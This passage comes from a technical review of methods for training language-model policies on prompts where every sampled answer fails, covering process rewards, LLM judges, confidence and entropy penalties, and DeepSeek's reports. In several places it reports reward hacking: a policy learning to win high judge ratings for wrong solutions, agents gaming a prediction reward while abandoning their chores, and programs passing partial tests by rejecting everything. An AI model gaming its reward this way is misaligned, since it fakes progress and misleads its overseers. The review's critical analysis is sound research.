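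About two thirds of VeriGate's gain comes from AMC. The percentages fit a set of 83 problems, of which VeriGate solved 23 and ordinary GRPO 12 or 13. Taken alone, that difference could be due to chance. But all three gated runs scored above 21% on AMC, while the three runs without a PRM (one of which used DAPO, a variant of GRPO) scored between 14% and 16%, so chance is a less convincing explanation. Agrawal and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so there is no direct measure of how much the results vary.

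The paper's abstract gives much larger improvements in average accuracy, about 20% for the smaller policy and 12% for the larger. These figures match the average relative gain across the six tests, which is pulled up by an 84% gain on AMC, from 15.1% to 27.7%. The larger policy improved by 1.6 percentage points, from 42.0% to 43.6%. It solved three of the 30 AIME problems instead of two, and that extra problem accounts for 8 points of the 12% figure. On GSM8K it did no better than ordinary GRPO, and on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench it gained less than one point.

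The gate also seems to make the choice of PRM less important. When the PRM was the only reward, the smaller policy was more than twice as accurate on MATH-500 with Math-Shepherd's PRM as with the Qwen PRM. In VeriGate, accuracy was 41.6% with the Qwen PRM and apparently 41.0% with Math-Shepherd's. We would expect this if most of the learning came from mixed groups, where neither PRM has any influence.

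Agrawal and colleagues also tried removing the gate and adding a weighted outcome reward to every step score, which worked less well. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, particularly on GSM8K and AMC. If this variant still summed later scores, the first step of a correct ten-step response would have received the outcome reward ten times, so the outcome reward itself would have favoured longer solutions.

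### Training only on prompts that had failed

A second experiment leaves the easier prompts out altogether. It uses the two sets of hard prompts described earlier, on which every sample still failed after an epoch of ordinary GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues trained the smaller policy on each set with three methods:

| Training prompts | Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,969 from MATH | Ordinary GRPO | 49.4% | 20.0% | 7.2% |
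| 2,969 from MATH | PRM-as-outcome reward | 64.5% | 36.4% | 18.1% |
| 2,969 from MATH | VeriGate | 68.0% | 35.0% | 22.9% |
| 280 from GSM8K | Ordinary GRPO | 61.5% | 34.0% | 15.7% |
| 280 from GSM8K | PRM-as-outcome reward | 64.5% | 34.2% | 13.3% |
| 280 from GSM8K | VeriGate | 64.4% | 36.0% | 15.7% |

On the MATH prompts, both PRM methods did far better than ordinary GRPO and scored close to each other. VeriGate was ahead on GSM8K, AMC and Minerva, and the merged score was ahead on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The merged-score run also showed the clearest signs of reward hacking, so good benchmark results evidently don't rule hacking out.

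The comparison with ordinary GRPO is harder to interpret. If nearly every group fails and there is no KL penalty, ordinary GRPO should hardly change the policy. Its two runs should then have ended near the same starting point, but they differ by 14 points on MATH-500 and 12 on GSM8K, so at least one must have moved far from it. The other five runs in the table all score between 34% and 36.4% on MATH-500, which suggests that ordinary GRPO on the hard MATH prompts most likely made the policy worse.

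Rare successes could have caused such damage. The trained policies answered just under 2% of the hard problems correctly, and at that rate up to about one group in eight contains a success. GRPO gives a lone success a large advantage, and on problems this hard some successes will be lucky guesses with bad reasoning. The PRM runs may therefore have looked good because they avoided this damage, not because the policy learned much. The starting policy's benchmark scores would show whether this was the case, but Agrawal and colleagues don't report them. They don't report scores for the untrained Qwen models either, so even in the main experiment we can't tell how much any method improved the policy. Scores published by a model's developer would be a poor substitute unless the prompts, length limits and sampling settings matched.

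There is little sign that the policy learned to solve its training prompts, since the outcome reward stayed close to zero under all three methods. A policy that solves a prompt 1.7% of the time fails eight attempts in a row 87% of the time, so it could already have had this success rate when the prompts were selected. Whatever raised the benchmark scores must have helped mainly on easier problems. It could have been better general reasoning or something simpler, such as finishing within 512 tokens or writing the answer in a form the program can read. Counting truncated and unreadable answers before and after training would show how much of the gain came from these simpler changes.

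Agrawal and colleagues also claim that VeriGate reduces the share of prompts with no reward substantially faster, but the figure they cite plots the share of responses that score above various PRM cut-offs. The paper reports the share of zero-reward prompts before and after an epoch only for ordinary GRPO, so the faster fall may be real, but the paper doesn't demonstrate it.

The paper acknowledges that "systematic PRM biases can still affect updates on degenerate prompts", meaning those where every response fails. The gate restricts where a bias can enter but does not reduce it there. On a training set as hard as DAPO-MATH, the PRM would still determine the updates on most prompts.

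### A judge that sees the reference solution

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, replace the PRM with a language model that acts as a judge. It gets the problem, the failed response and a reference solution, and it looks for the first mistake. Because it can compare each step with the reference, it doesn't have to solve the problem itself. If $s$ is the share of the response before the first mistake, a failed response earns

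$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(s-\gamma)}},$$

where β is apparently 10 and γ is 0.5. GRPO then normalises these rewards as usual.

In the fraction problem, the first mistake comes at step 3 in B, step 1 in C and step 4 in D, so $s$ is 0.50, 0 and 0.75 and the rewards are 0.50, 0.01 and 0.92. In a group of B, D and two copies of C, the advantages are +0.37 for B, −0.92 for each C and +1.47 for D. These advantages rank the responses correctly, and the PRM's false positive on D's last step has no effect because the judge uses the reference solution. But a single advantage applies to the whole of each response, so the update also reinforces the mistake at the end of D.

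Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified case that shows both the benefit and the cost. A solution has two steps. The policy gets the first right with probability $p$ and, if it does, gets the second right with probability $q$. With two responses per group, the average pushes towards the correct steps are proportional to:

| Reward | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | $p(1-p)\,q$ | $p\,q(1-q)$ |
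| Partial credit | $p(1-p)$ | $p^2q(1-q)$ |

If $q$ is 0.02, the model learns the first step fifty times as fast with partial credit, because a response no longer has to be fully correct for its first step to be rewarded. The second step improves more slowly, by a factor of $p$. When a half-right response is compared with one that is wrong from the start, it gets a positive advantage for both of its steps, including the wrong one. Chen and colleagues prove that partial credit is still ahead after every update if $p$ and $q$ both start at one half. The proof assumes that the judge always finds the first mistake.

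In their experiments, the judge scored only all-fail groups, and only in the first three of twelve epochs. The training problems came from AIME competitions between 1997 and 2023, with eight responses per prompt and up to 8,192 tokens each. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests:

| Policy | Before training | GRPO | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.9% | 63.7% | 64.9% to 66.2% |
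| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.6% | 53.1% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 39.9% | 40.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.7% | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 78.8% | 79.2% | 80.2% |

(The range for the 7-billion-parameter policy covers four different judges.)

The best-tuned results show small gains over GRPO in all five policies. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, Chen and colleagues also report four repeated runs with each of two judges. These averaged 64.9% and 64.6%, with a standard deviation of about 0.4, which is about one point above GRPO's 63.7%. The GRPO score appears to come from a single run, so part of the gap could be chance. Results also vary across individual tests, and the judge made results slightly worse on some.

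Another comparison counts the problems that a policy solves at least once in 16 attempts. Of 209 problems across five tests, the policy trained with the judge solved ten that the GRPO policy didn't, and the GRPO policy solved one that the judge-trained policy didn't. This is better evidence than average accuracy that feedback on failures can widen the set of problems a policy can solve, though it too may come from a single pair of runs.

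Chen and colleagues also trained only on all-fail groups. They sampled six responses to each problem in a fixed training set, kept the groups where all six were wrong, and updated the models using the judge's scores. For comparison, they trained the same models on correct responses only. The last column gives accuracy on the whole training set, including problems that weren't all-fail.

| Policy and training data | Average of four tests | Training problems |
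|---|---|---|
| 14B, before training | 48.8% | 31.7% |
| 14B, failed groups only | 50.0% | 30.1% |
| 14B, correct responses only | 49.5% | 38.7% |
| 32B, before training | 52.7% | 34.6% |
| 32B, failed groups only | 54.8% | 36.5% |
| 32B, correct responses only | 54.2% | 41.9% |

Training on failures helped on the tests about as much as training on successes, but it hardly improved accuracy on the training problems. This resembles the VeriGate run on hard prompts, except that here we know the starting scores and can see that the policies improved. The gain was only one or two points on small tests. The experiment doesn't show that the judge's ranking caused it, because there was no run with uninformative scores.

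Chen and colleagues find the method most useful when responses are largely correct but reach the length limit, which is common with models that average 6,000 tokens per response. When responses go wrong early, there is less correct reasoning for the judge to credit, and its errors can add noise. The formula gives almost full credit to a truncated response without a mistake, so the method preserves good reasoning but doesn't teach the policy to finish sooner.

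Giving a judge the reference solution doesn't make it safe to optimise against for long. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, a policy learned to get high ratings for wrong solutions from a model that also had the reference, though the rating was the only reward in those experiments. Using the judge only on all-fail groups and stopping it after three epochs gives the policy much less opportunity to learn to exploit it.

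### A reward that the policy can earn without the task

An added reward that matters only on all-fail groups can still ruin training. The clearest example is the agents described earlier that do simulated household chores and get a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. A single independent researcher ran these experiments, and the extra reward came from a simple rule, not a PRM.

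The prediction reward is tiny compared with the reward for finishing a chore, so it matters mainly when every attempt in a group fails and GRPO's normalisation magnifies it. The effect is much like that of VeriGate's gate.

With this reward and ordinary GRPO, policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all collapsed. Their predictions became almost perfect, and they used up all 50 allowed moves without finishing the chore. The researcher changed one part of the set-up at a time for the 4-billion-parameter policy and tested each version on 140 games:

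| Prediction reward | Division by the standard deviation | All-fail groups | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Kept | 42.9% |
| Yes | Yes | Kept | 0.7% |
| Yes | Yes | Dropped | 40.7% |
| Yes | No | Kept | 52.9% |
| No | No | Kept | 57.9% |

The collapse happened only when the prediction reward, the division and the all-fail groups were combined. Without the division, success returned to the baseline level, but the prediction reward still didn't help, since the policy did at least as well without it. Differences of five or ten points here could be due to chance, and most versions had only one training run. The fall to almost zero was much larger, and it happened in every run that kept the reward unchanged, kept the division and had no other safeguard.

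The update favours attempts with predictable observations, so the agent keeps to familiar situations and completes fewer chores. More groups then fail completely, which gives the prediction reward more influence and reinforces the effect. In one run, the share of all-fail groups rose to 100% and stayed there. Switching off the division after the collapse didn't help, because the policy no longer produced any successes to learn from.

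One control run replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of similar size. Success fell to 23.4% but never reached zero. The baseline scored 49.5% in the same kind of evaluation during training. Random errors on all-fail groups seem to be harmful once the normalisation magnifies them. Only a reward that the policy could learn to control led to complete failure, which fits the difference between noise and bias.

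These agents' failure is not good evidence that VeriGate will fail the same way, because a PRM's scores are somewhat related to correctness, whereas an agent can predict its observations perfectly without attempting the task. VeriGate also trained for 900 steps without collapsing. But VeriGate divides by the standard deviation on the same groups where these agents went wrong, and its ablations don't include a run without that division. On a harder training set, where most groups fail and the PRM is less accurate, the same loop could start if the PRM favoured a style that made successes rarer.

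### Telling partial credit from bias

The experiments with VeriGate and with the judge do not show whether the gains come from the ranking of failures or from some side effect of updating on them. One test is to shuffle the merged scores among the responses in each all-fail group, which keeps the scores' size and spread but removes the information about which response is better. If the real scores do no better than the shuffled ones, the ranking isn't helping. A third run should skip all-fail groups entirely, because shuffled scores can themselves harm training, which would make them too easy to beat.

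Testing for bias needs a different control, because biased scores would also differ from shuffled ones. Researchers could rank the failures by word count or number of steps alone and train on that ranking. If the policy then improved as much as it does with the PRM, length or format could explain the gain. This comparison would be especially useful for VeriGate, because its advantages favour longer responses.

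The choice of test problems also matters. Researchers could split the 2,969 hard prompts at random, train on one half, and hold back the other. After training, they would sample both halves many times and compare the success rates with the starting policy's. Equal improvement on both halves would point to better general skill or formatting. A larger improvement on the training half would show that the policy had learned something about those particular problems.

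For some problems, a program can verify partial credit. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) breaks each training problem into sub-questions whose answers are known but hidden from the policy. When fewer than four of eight responses to a problem are correct, the policy gets a new prompt that asks the sub-questions first and then the original question. A correct sub-answer earns credit only if all the earlier ones are correct too. Half of the reward depends on the sub-answers, and the other half requires all the sub-answers and the final answer to be correct.

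With Qwen3-8B and 2,400 problems from DAPO-MATH, this raised average accuracy on four tests to 65.9%, compared with 55.8% for the outcome check alone. On a second training set, the figures were 62.4% and 53.6%. These gains are much larger than those from VeriGate or the judge, but partial credit is only one possible reason. The sub-questions also show the policy how to approach the problem, and the method applies to groups with up to three successes, not only all-fail ones.

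Researchers could also use such sub-answers to check a PRM. In the fraction problem, a sub-question might ask for the denominator in terms of $x$, which B and D get right and C gets wrong. Researchers could collect failed responses to many problems and count the correct sub-answers in each before its first mistake. If the PRM's scores rose with that count among responses of similar length and format, this would be direct evidence that the scores measure progress towards a solution.

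## Training on all-fail prompts without a learned process reward

A PRM is only worth using on all-fail prompts if it does better than simpler methods that avoid its errors. A developer can skip the prompt, sample more attempts, penalise the failed attempts without a PRM, or change the task until some attempts succeed. Each method has its own drawbacks and biases.

### Skipping the prompt

*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, a widely used way of skipping prompts. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the training code discards every group whose responses are all wrong or all right. It then draws new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. In ordinary GRPO, the discarded groups would stay in the batch and add only zeros to the average, making the update smaller and noisier.

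*DAPO* adds several changes to GRPO one after another and tests a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy after each. The last change, dynamic sampling, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain. The test has only 30 problems, although the score averages 32 attempts at each.

The price is the extra responses. *DAPO* argues that these need not slow training much, because each step has to wait for its longest responses anyway. That is less convincing when mixed groups are rare. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO's own problem set, where the policy at first solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch. Filling one batch with mixed groups then took about fifty times as many responses. The last column averages six mathematics tests:

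| Method | Responses generated | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 541,000 | 1,056 | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, limited budget | 827,000 | 32 | 35.1% |
| Dynamic sampling, as many updates as GRPO | 2,859,000 | 1,056 | 49.6% |

Dynamic sampling used five times as many responses as GRPO for the same number of updates and didn't improve results. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained on easier problems, it raised the score from 31.1% to 32.9%, using about two and a half times as many responses.

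*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling discards hard prompts and so biases training towards problems of middling difficulty. Dynamic sampling does shift the batch this way, because it replaces all-fail groups with groups from other prompts, mostly easier ones. But ordinary GRPO learns nothing from an all-fail group either. With 16 responses per group, a prompt with a 1% success rate produces a mixed group 15% of the times it is sampled under either method. Permanently removing failed prompts from the training set loses more, because the policy can't return to them once it has improved.

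*Prompt replay* (2026) saves some computation by storing and reusing prompts that recently gave a strong signal. Accuracy rose faster than in the baseline run but then levelled off, and the two runs' accuracies converged. Reusing these prompts therefore doesn't seem to teach the policy to solve more problems.

### Sampling the prompt more

A prompt discarded after 16 failed responses might have produced a success if more had been sampled. For a prompt with success rate $p$, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about $3/p$ responses, which is 300 at a success rate of 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%. A budget of 8,192 responses per step covers 512 prompts with 16 responses each, but only 27 prompts with 300 each.

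Most prompts don't need so many responses. If sampling stops as soon as a group contains both a correct and a wrong response, a prompt with a 50% success rate takes three responses on average and one with a 1% success rate takes about a hundred. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes adaptive sampling of this general kind, which gives hard prompts more attempts than easy ones. This helps when successes are rare, but a prompt that the policy can't solve at all would use every attempt the developer allows.

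A few successes in a large group don't produce a large update. Under Bay and Yearick's formula, three correct responses among 300 give a factor of 0.10, a fifth of the value for an even split between correct and incorrect responses. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) therefore amplifies the advantages of the rare correct responses that dynamic sampling finds on hard prompts.

Amplification also reinforces lucky guesses. *DAPO* rewrote its training problems so that every answer is an integer, which makes answers easy to check but also easier to guess. If a policy solves a problem properly once in a thousand attempts and guesses the answer correctly just as often, half of its successes contain bad reasoning. The outcome check passes them all, so heavy sampling of very hard prompts also produces false positives.

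A developer can also make the samples more varied. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses each prompt's history to adjust the sampling temperature, which controls how often the policy picks unlikely tokens, and reports better average accuracy on several mathematics tests. On an all-fail prompt, a higher temperature helps only if the less likely responses include correct ones, and it also causes more mistakes in steps that the policy usually gets right.

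### Penalising confident mistakes

Feng and colleagues train on the failed responses using LENS, which penalises a wrong response more heavily the more confident the policy was in it.

They derive the penalty by treating the policy as if it were a reward model. Suppose that a response's probability $\pi$, divided by a constant $D$ for the prompt, estimates the chance that the response is correct. Fitting this estimate to right-or-wrong labels with the cross-entropy loss gives each wrong response a reward of $-\pi/(D-\pi)$. The probability of a whole response shrinks with its length, so in practice they use $\bar{\pi}$, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They can't estimate $D$ from a group with no correct response, so they set it to twice the highest $\bar{\pi}$ in the group. The reward becomes

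$$r_i = -\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\bar{\pi}_i}{2\bar{\pi}_{\max} - \bar{\pi}_i}.$$

When every sample in a group fails, the method subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by 0.25, on the view that this signal is weaker than a real success.

The table applies the formula to an all-fail group for the fraction problem, with invented confidences. The advantages are those before multiplication by 0.25.

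| Response | Confidence $\bar{\pi}$ | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (wrong at step 3) | 0.80 | −0.200 | −0.025 |
| C (wrong at step 1), twice | 0.60 | −0.125 | +0.050 |
| D (wrong at step 4) | 0.90 | −0.250 | −0.075 |

The update makes C more likely and D less likely, even though D made more progress. Real confidence values could favour D, but a nearly correct response may well have high confidence, because the policy assigns high probability to the steps it does well.

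Setting $D$ from the group also makes the penalty depend on how confident the policy was in each failure relative to the others in the group. Halving every confidence in the table would leave the rewards unchanged, so LENS penalises the most confident failure in a group even when the policy was unsure of all of them.

In training on MATH and part of DAPO's problem set, LENS raised the MATH accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 54.1% to 56.6% and that of Qwen2.5-3B from 67.1% to 68.6%, averaged over two runs. In these runs, LENS also changed the penalties in mixed groups. To separate the two changes, Feng and colleagues ran each version once with Llama on another training set. Accuracy was 56.9% with GRPO, 58.1% when only all-fail groups got the new rewards, and 58.6% with both changes.

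So training on the all-fail groups may add about one point, with almost no extra computation. No run with shuffled confidences tested whether the ranking matters.

### Penalising tokens by entropy

Le and colleagues don't rank the failures at all. Their method, RL-ZVP, lowers the probability of every failed response and varies the penalty from token to token. It uses the entropy $H_t$ of the policy's distribution over the next token, which is high where the policy is undecided and near zero where it is almost certain. In an all-fail group, the advantage of a token is

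$$\hat{A}_t = -\alpha\left(\max_k H_k - H_t\right),$$

where the maximum is over the tokens of the same response and α is 0.1. If the highest entropy is 2.0, a token with entropy 0.1 gets −0.19 and one with entropy 1.8 gets −0.02. The aim is to spare the points where the reasoning could branch, so that the policy can try those branches again. In groups where every response is correct, each token gets a positive advantage of $\alpha H_t$. Mixed groups use ordinary GRPO.

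RL-ZVP raised average accuracy from 49.9% to 55.1% for the 8-billion-parameter policy and from 31.1% to 33.9% for the smaller one, with the same number of responses as GRPO. In the larger run, GRPO's accuracy dropped sharply over the first 200 updates before it recovered, while RL-ZVP's rose smoothly.

Many of the early failures in that run may have been answers that were in the wrong format or cut off, rather than mathematical errors. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy in the VeriGate experiments solved about 17% of DAPO-MATH prompts at least once in eight attempts. It would be odd for a newer model five times the size to manage only 2% without many formatting or truncation failures. If that explanation is right, penalties on failed responses might help mainly by discouraging a bad format.

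The ablation on the smaller policy separates all-fail from all-correct groups. Accuracy is the average of three tests:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.8% |
| With penalties on all-fail groups only | 47.3% |
| With rewards on all-correct groups only | 47.8% |
| With both (RL-ZVP) | 49.9% |
| With both, but fixed advantages of −1 and +1 | 46.9% |

The all-fail penalties add half a point on their own and about two points once the all-correct rewards are in place. Accuracy is also sensitive to α, at 46.8% with α = 0.05 and 45.8% with α = 0.30. Le and colleagues conclude from the last row that the entropy weighting is essential. But advantages of −1 and +1 are also much larger than most of those they replace, so the harm may have come from their size. A run with smaller fixed advantages, such as −0.1 and +0.1, would settle this.

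### What the penalties do on average

Giving every failed response the same penalty does very little, on average, to drive the policy towards something new. The sum used earlier to analyse PROGRS shows that an advantage of −1 for every wrong response gives an average update of $\nabla p$, the direction that raises the success rate $p$ fastest. But $\nabla p$ shrinks in proportion to $p$. On a prompt that the policy almost never solves, nearly all of the update from any one group is noise, and all of it is noise if $p$ is exactly zero.

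Confidence weights change this average. If $w$ is the weight on a wrong response, the average update lowers the expected value of $w$ over the policy's failures, just as training on PRM scores raises the expected score. LENS therefore uses the policy's own confidence, with the sign reversed, in place of VeriGate's PRM. Confidence is also a proxy, and a policy could reduce its penalty by becoming less certain of everything it writes on these prompts. Feng and colleagues saw no collapse in more than 1,000 training steps.

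Entropy weights affect the average update less than might be expected. The entropy at a given position is the same whichever token the policy picks there, so the penalties on the possible tokens largely cancel. The weights still have some influence through clipping, the maximum entropy in the formula, and the length of the response. The objective divides by length, so each token in a long failure gets a smaller penalty than one in a short failure, which favours long failures. Le and colleagues found that responses grew steadily longer and took this as a sign of richer reasoning. The division by length could have contributed, although it favours short responses in all-correct groups.

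### How a penalty on a wrong answer can lower a right one

The cancellation holds over many samples, but a single update can do harm. A language model turns a raw score for each option into a probability. Penalising a sampled option lowers its raw score and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of the freed probability goes to the other options that were already most likely.

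Suppose the policy chooses between a common wrong answer, a rare wrong answer and the correct one. The table shows the effect of one large penalty on each of the wrong answers:

| Answer | Before | Penalty on the common one | Penalty on the rare one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common wrong answer | 94% | 93.4% | 98.8% |
| Rare wrong answer | 5% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Correct answer | 1% | 1.07% | 0.41% |

Penalising the rare wrong answer cuts the probability of the correct answer by more than half. The policy samples the common wrong answer nineteen times as often, so over many samples the small gains from penalising it outweigh the large losses. But a run on a large training set may use a prompt only a few times, and a single sample of the rare wrong answer can then make an already unlikely correct answer much less likely.

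In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this effect persists over a whole run. They measured whether the negative part of each earlier update had moved the policy towards the final model's responses. It did so steadily when training used only penalties. In PPO and GRPO, which also reinforce successes, they found no such stable direction, and the penalties mainly offset the positive updates. An all-fail prompt falls between these cases, because it gets only penalties while other prompts in the same run also get positive updates.

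Real responses also share text, which the table leaves out. Response D contains the same three correct steps as response A, so a penalty on all of D's tokens also makes the start of A less likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured this effect with small models. For each question, they restored the original weights, made one GRPO update on eight responses, and checked how the probability of the correct responses had changed. On some questions it hardly rose, and on others it fell. When they set the negative advantages to zero, the gains on many of these questions were several times as large.

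The questions with the smallest gains had wrong responses that were nearly right, or that gave the right answer in the wrong format. In Deng and colleagues' theory, this happens because the model's internal representations of the right and wrong text are similar. They tested only mixed groups, where training also directly raises the probability of the correct responses. An all-fail group has no correct responses to offset the damage, so one would expect it to be worse there, but they didn't test this.

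One remedy is to reduce the penalty on tokens that most resemble those of the group's correct responses. This can't work on an all-fail group, which has no correct response to compare with. Removing penalties altogether isn't a good alternative, since it lowered average accuracy by 1.3% in one training run.

### Partial credit from program tests

All these methods depend on what the policy already samples. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to make success reachable on problems that their starting model never solved. The problems come from Manufactoria, a puzzle game. They invented a small programming language for it, so the model could not have seen solutions in its training data. A program must sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In the HAS family of puzzles, it must accept tapes that contain a given colour sequence and reject all others.

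The starting model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, solved none of the HAS problems in 128 attempts each. For a single problem, 128 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Across all 100 test problems, the 12,800 failures put the average success rate below about 0.02%. These failures are much stronger evidence of inability than the eight or sixteen that define an all-fail group in most experiments.

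GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of tests each program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. After they switched back to the strict reward, the share of programs that passed every test stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The trained policy also solved all the test problems.

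A rough calculation suggests that such a small start could be enough. Each step uses 768 responses, so a success rate of 0.01% would produce one fully correct program about every thirteen steps. GRPO gives a lone success in a group of 16 an advantage of +3.87. All 742 training problems in the family need much the same trick, so one success helps with the rest. Problems in a mixed mathematics set have less in common, and Sun and colleagues warn that such a set would dilute the signal from any single hard problem.

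Test-based credit doesn't involve a learned model, but a policy can still exploit it. A program that rejects every tape passes every test where rejection is correct. That may be one reason the partial reward levelled off with almost no complete solutions. Here the strict reward removed the incentive to keep producing such programs, because it gives them no credit.

The method failed on a harder family of puzzles. The share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and no program passed every test. The method also depends on tests that can score an incomplete solution, which programming problems have but most mathematics problems don't.

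### Easier problems and hints

Training first on an easier version of the problem can replace partial credit. Sun and colleagues trained the policy on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The policy reached near-complete success when the intermediate family involved matching colour patterns, but stayed at a low success rate when the family involved treating colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. The easier problem evidently has to require the same kind of solution as the hard one, and a developer may not know in advance which problems do.

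A hint or a partial solution directly makes the original problem easier. In the earlier example of a ten-step solution, where the policy gets each step right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts from the start, but 12.5% of the time if the prompt supplies the first seven steps. About two thirds of groups of eight samples would then contain a success. However, the policy practises only the last three steps and may come to rely on the help. To solve the problem alone, it also has to learn the first seven, so the developer would need to shorten the hint as training goes on. The sub-questions in SCOPE-RL raise a similar concern.

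Sun and colleagues tried giving the policy a hint, the tests its program had failed, and then having it continue writing. Combined with reusing earlier successful responses, this made the sudden improvement happen sooner but made training less stable. A common failure was that the policy kept its wrong solution despite the feedback.

### Against a process reward

The main experiments with LENS, RL-ZVP and test-based credit compare them with GRPO or other methods that don't use a PRM. The VeriGate experiments included a DAPO run on the same small policy, and VeriGate did much better than DAPO on AMC. This favours the PRM, but it is one run on one small test. A fair comparison would also have to count computation, since a PRM must read every failed response and dynamic sampling must generate new ones.

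The published gains from all-fail groups range from about half a point to three points, but they can't be ranked across papers because the policies, training problems and tests differ. A direct comparison would be simple to run, because LENS and the merged-score version of VeriGate both assign one number to each failed response. A developer could keep the policy, prompts and normalisation fixed and swap only that number.

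## What developers of large models report

Most of the experiments described so far used policies of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and many ran for only a few hundred training steps. Technical reports from companies that train much larger models show which rewards those companies trusted in long, costly runs. But the reports rarely include a second run in which only the reward changes, and each company decides which failures to disclose. Three reports from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights, show how its use of learned rewards changed between January 2025 and June 2026.

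### Why DeepSeek-R1 used no PRM

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasoning models built on the same 671-billion-parameter base model. The first, R1-Zero, was trained with GRPO alone. It received one reward when a program confirmed its final answer or its code passed the tests, and an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning inside specified tags. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

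DeepSeek decided against using a process reward model (PRM), partly because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and labels for them are hard to obtain. It also found that learned reward models, whether they score outcomes or steps, are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would take substantial computation and complicate training.

R1-Zero's training run was long enough to make the concern about reward hacking plausible. When Cheng and colleagues used PRM scores as the only reward, training broke down at about step 270, and R1-Zero trained for almost forty times as many steps. The KL penalty would have offered little protection, because the policy could still move far from where it started. The penalty's weight was 0.001, a fortieth of the weight in *DeepSeekMath*, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps.

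However, *DeepSeek-R1* gives no results from a run with a PRM. Its graph of reward hacking is from training with a reward model that scored how helpful responses to general requests were. As that reward rose, the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. The policy evidently got worse at programming, but the graph doesn't show whether its responses became less helpful, because Codeforces doesn't measure helpfulness.

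DeepSeek tried to keep known biases out of this reward model. The preferred and rejected responses in its 66,000 training pairs were of comparable length. Another model judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order. The reward model scored only the final summary of each response, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Even so, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use risked reward hacking.

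A full-size control run with a PRM would have been expensive. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek values at $202,000. But DeepSeek published a controlled test of a different reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, so a small test of a PRM should have been affordable too. Readers can't tell whether DeepSeek ran one and left out the results.

DeepSeek used a learned judge to select training examples for R1. For some problems that rules couldn't check, an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared responses with the reference answer, and DeepSeek kept only the responses that V3 judged correct for supervised training. The judge could still make mistakes, but the policy couldn't adapt to them over thousands of updates.

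### Small rewards on all-fail prompts

R1-Zero's training sampled 16 responses to each question and made only 1.6 passes through the question set, so most questions with a 1% success rate would have given no accuracy signal unless training on other questions had first made them easier.

When every response to a prompt fails, the format reward could still differ between responses, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would give that difference full weight. The format reward no longer has this effect once every response uses the tags.

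R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for R1 based on the share of words in the target language. This reward can still vary when every response to a prompt is wrong but has the right format. The update then depends entirely on this share, even if it differs between responses by only one or two words in a hundred.

DeepSeek ran its controlled test of this language reward on the 7-billion-parameter model. The reward kept the language consistent, left mathematical performance about the same and slightly lowered coding performance. It did not cause a collapse like the one the prediction reward caused in the household agents, possibly because a policy can write in a single language and still solve the problem, whereas the agents earned their reward most easily by avoiding the task. This explanation is untested, since the report doesn't separate the reward's effect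 on prompts where every sample fails from its effect on other prompts.

### A learned grader for proofs

Avoiding learned rewards is harder when the task is to prove a theorem. A proof often has no final answer for a program to check, and even a correct answer may come from bad reasoning. Software such as Lean can check a proof reliably, but only if the proof is written in a formal language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model, the verifier, to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose.

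The verifier reads a problem and a proof without seeing a reference solution. It lists any faults and gives the whole proof a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. The verifier examines the reasoning but, unlike a PRM, doesn't score each step separately.

To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems from online contest archives, generated proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs. If the mathematicians' score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier receives a reward of $1-|s'-s|$, provided its response has the right format.

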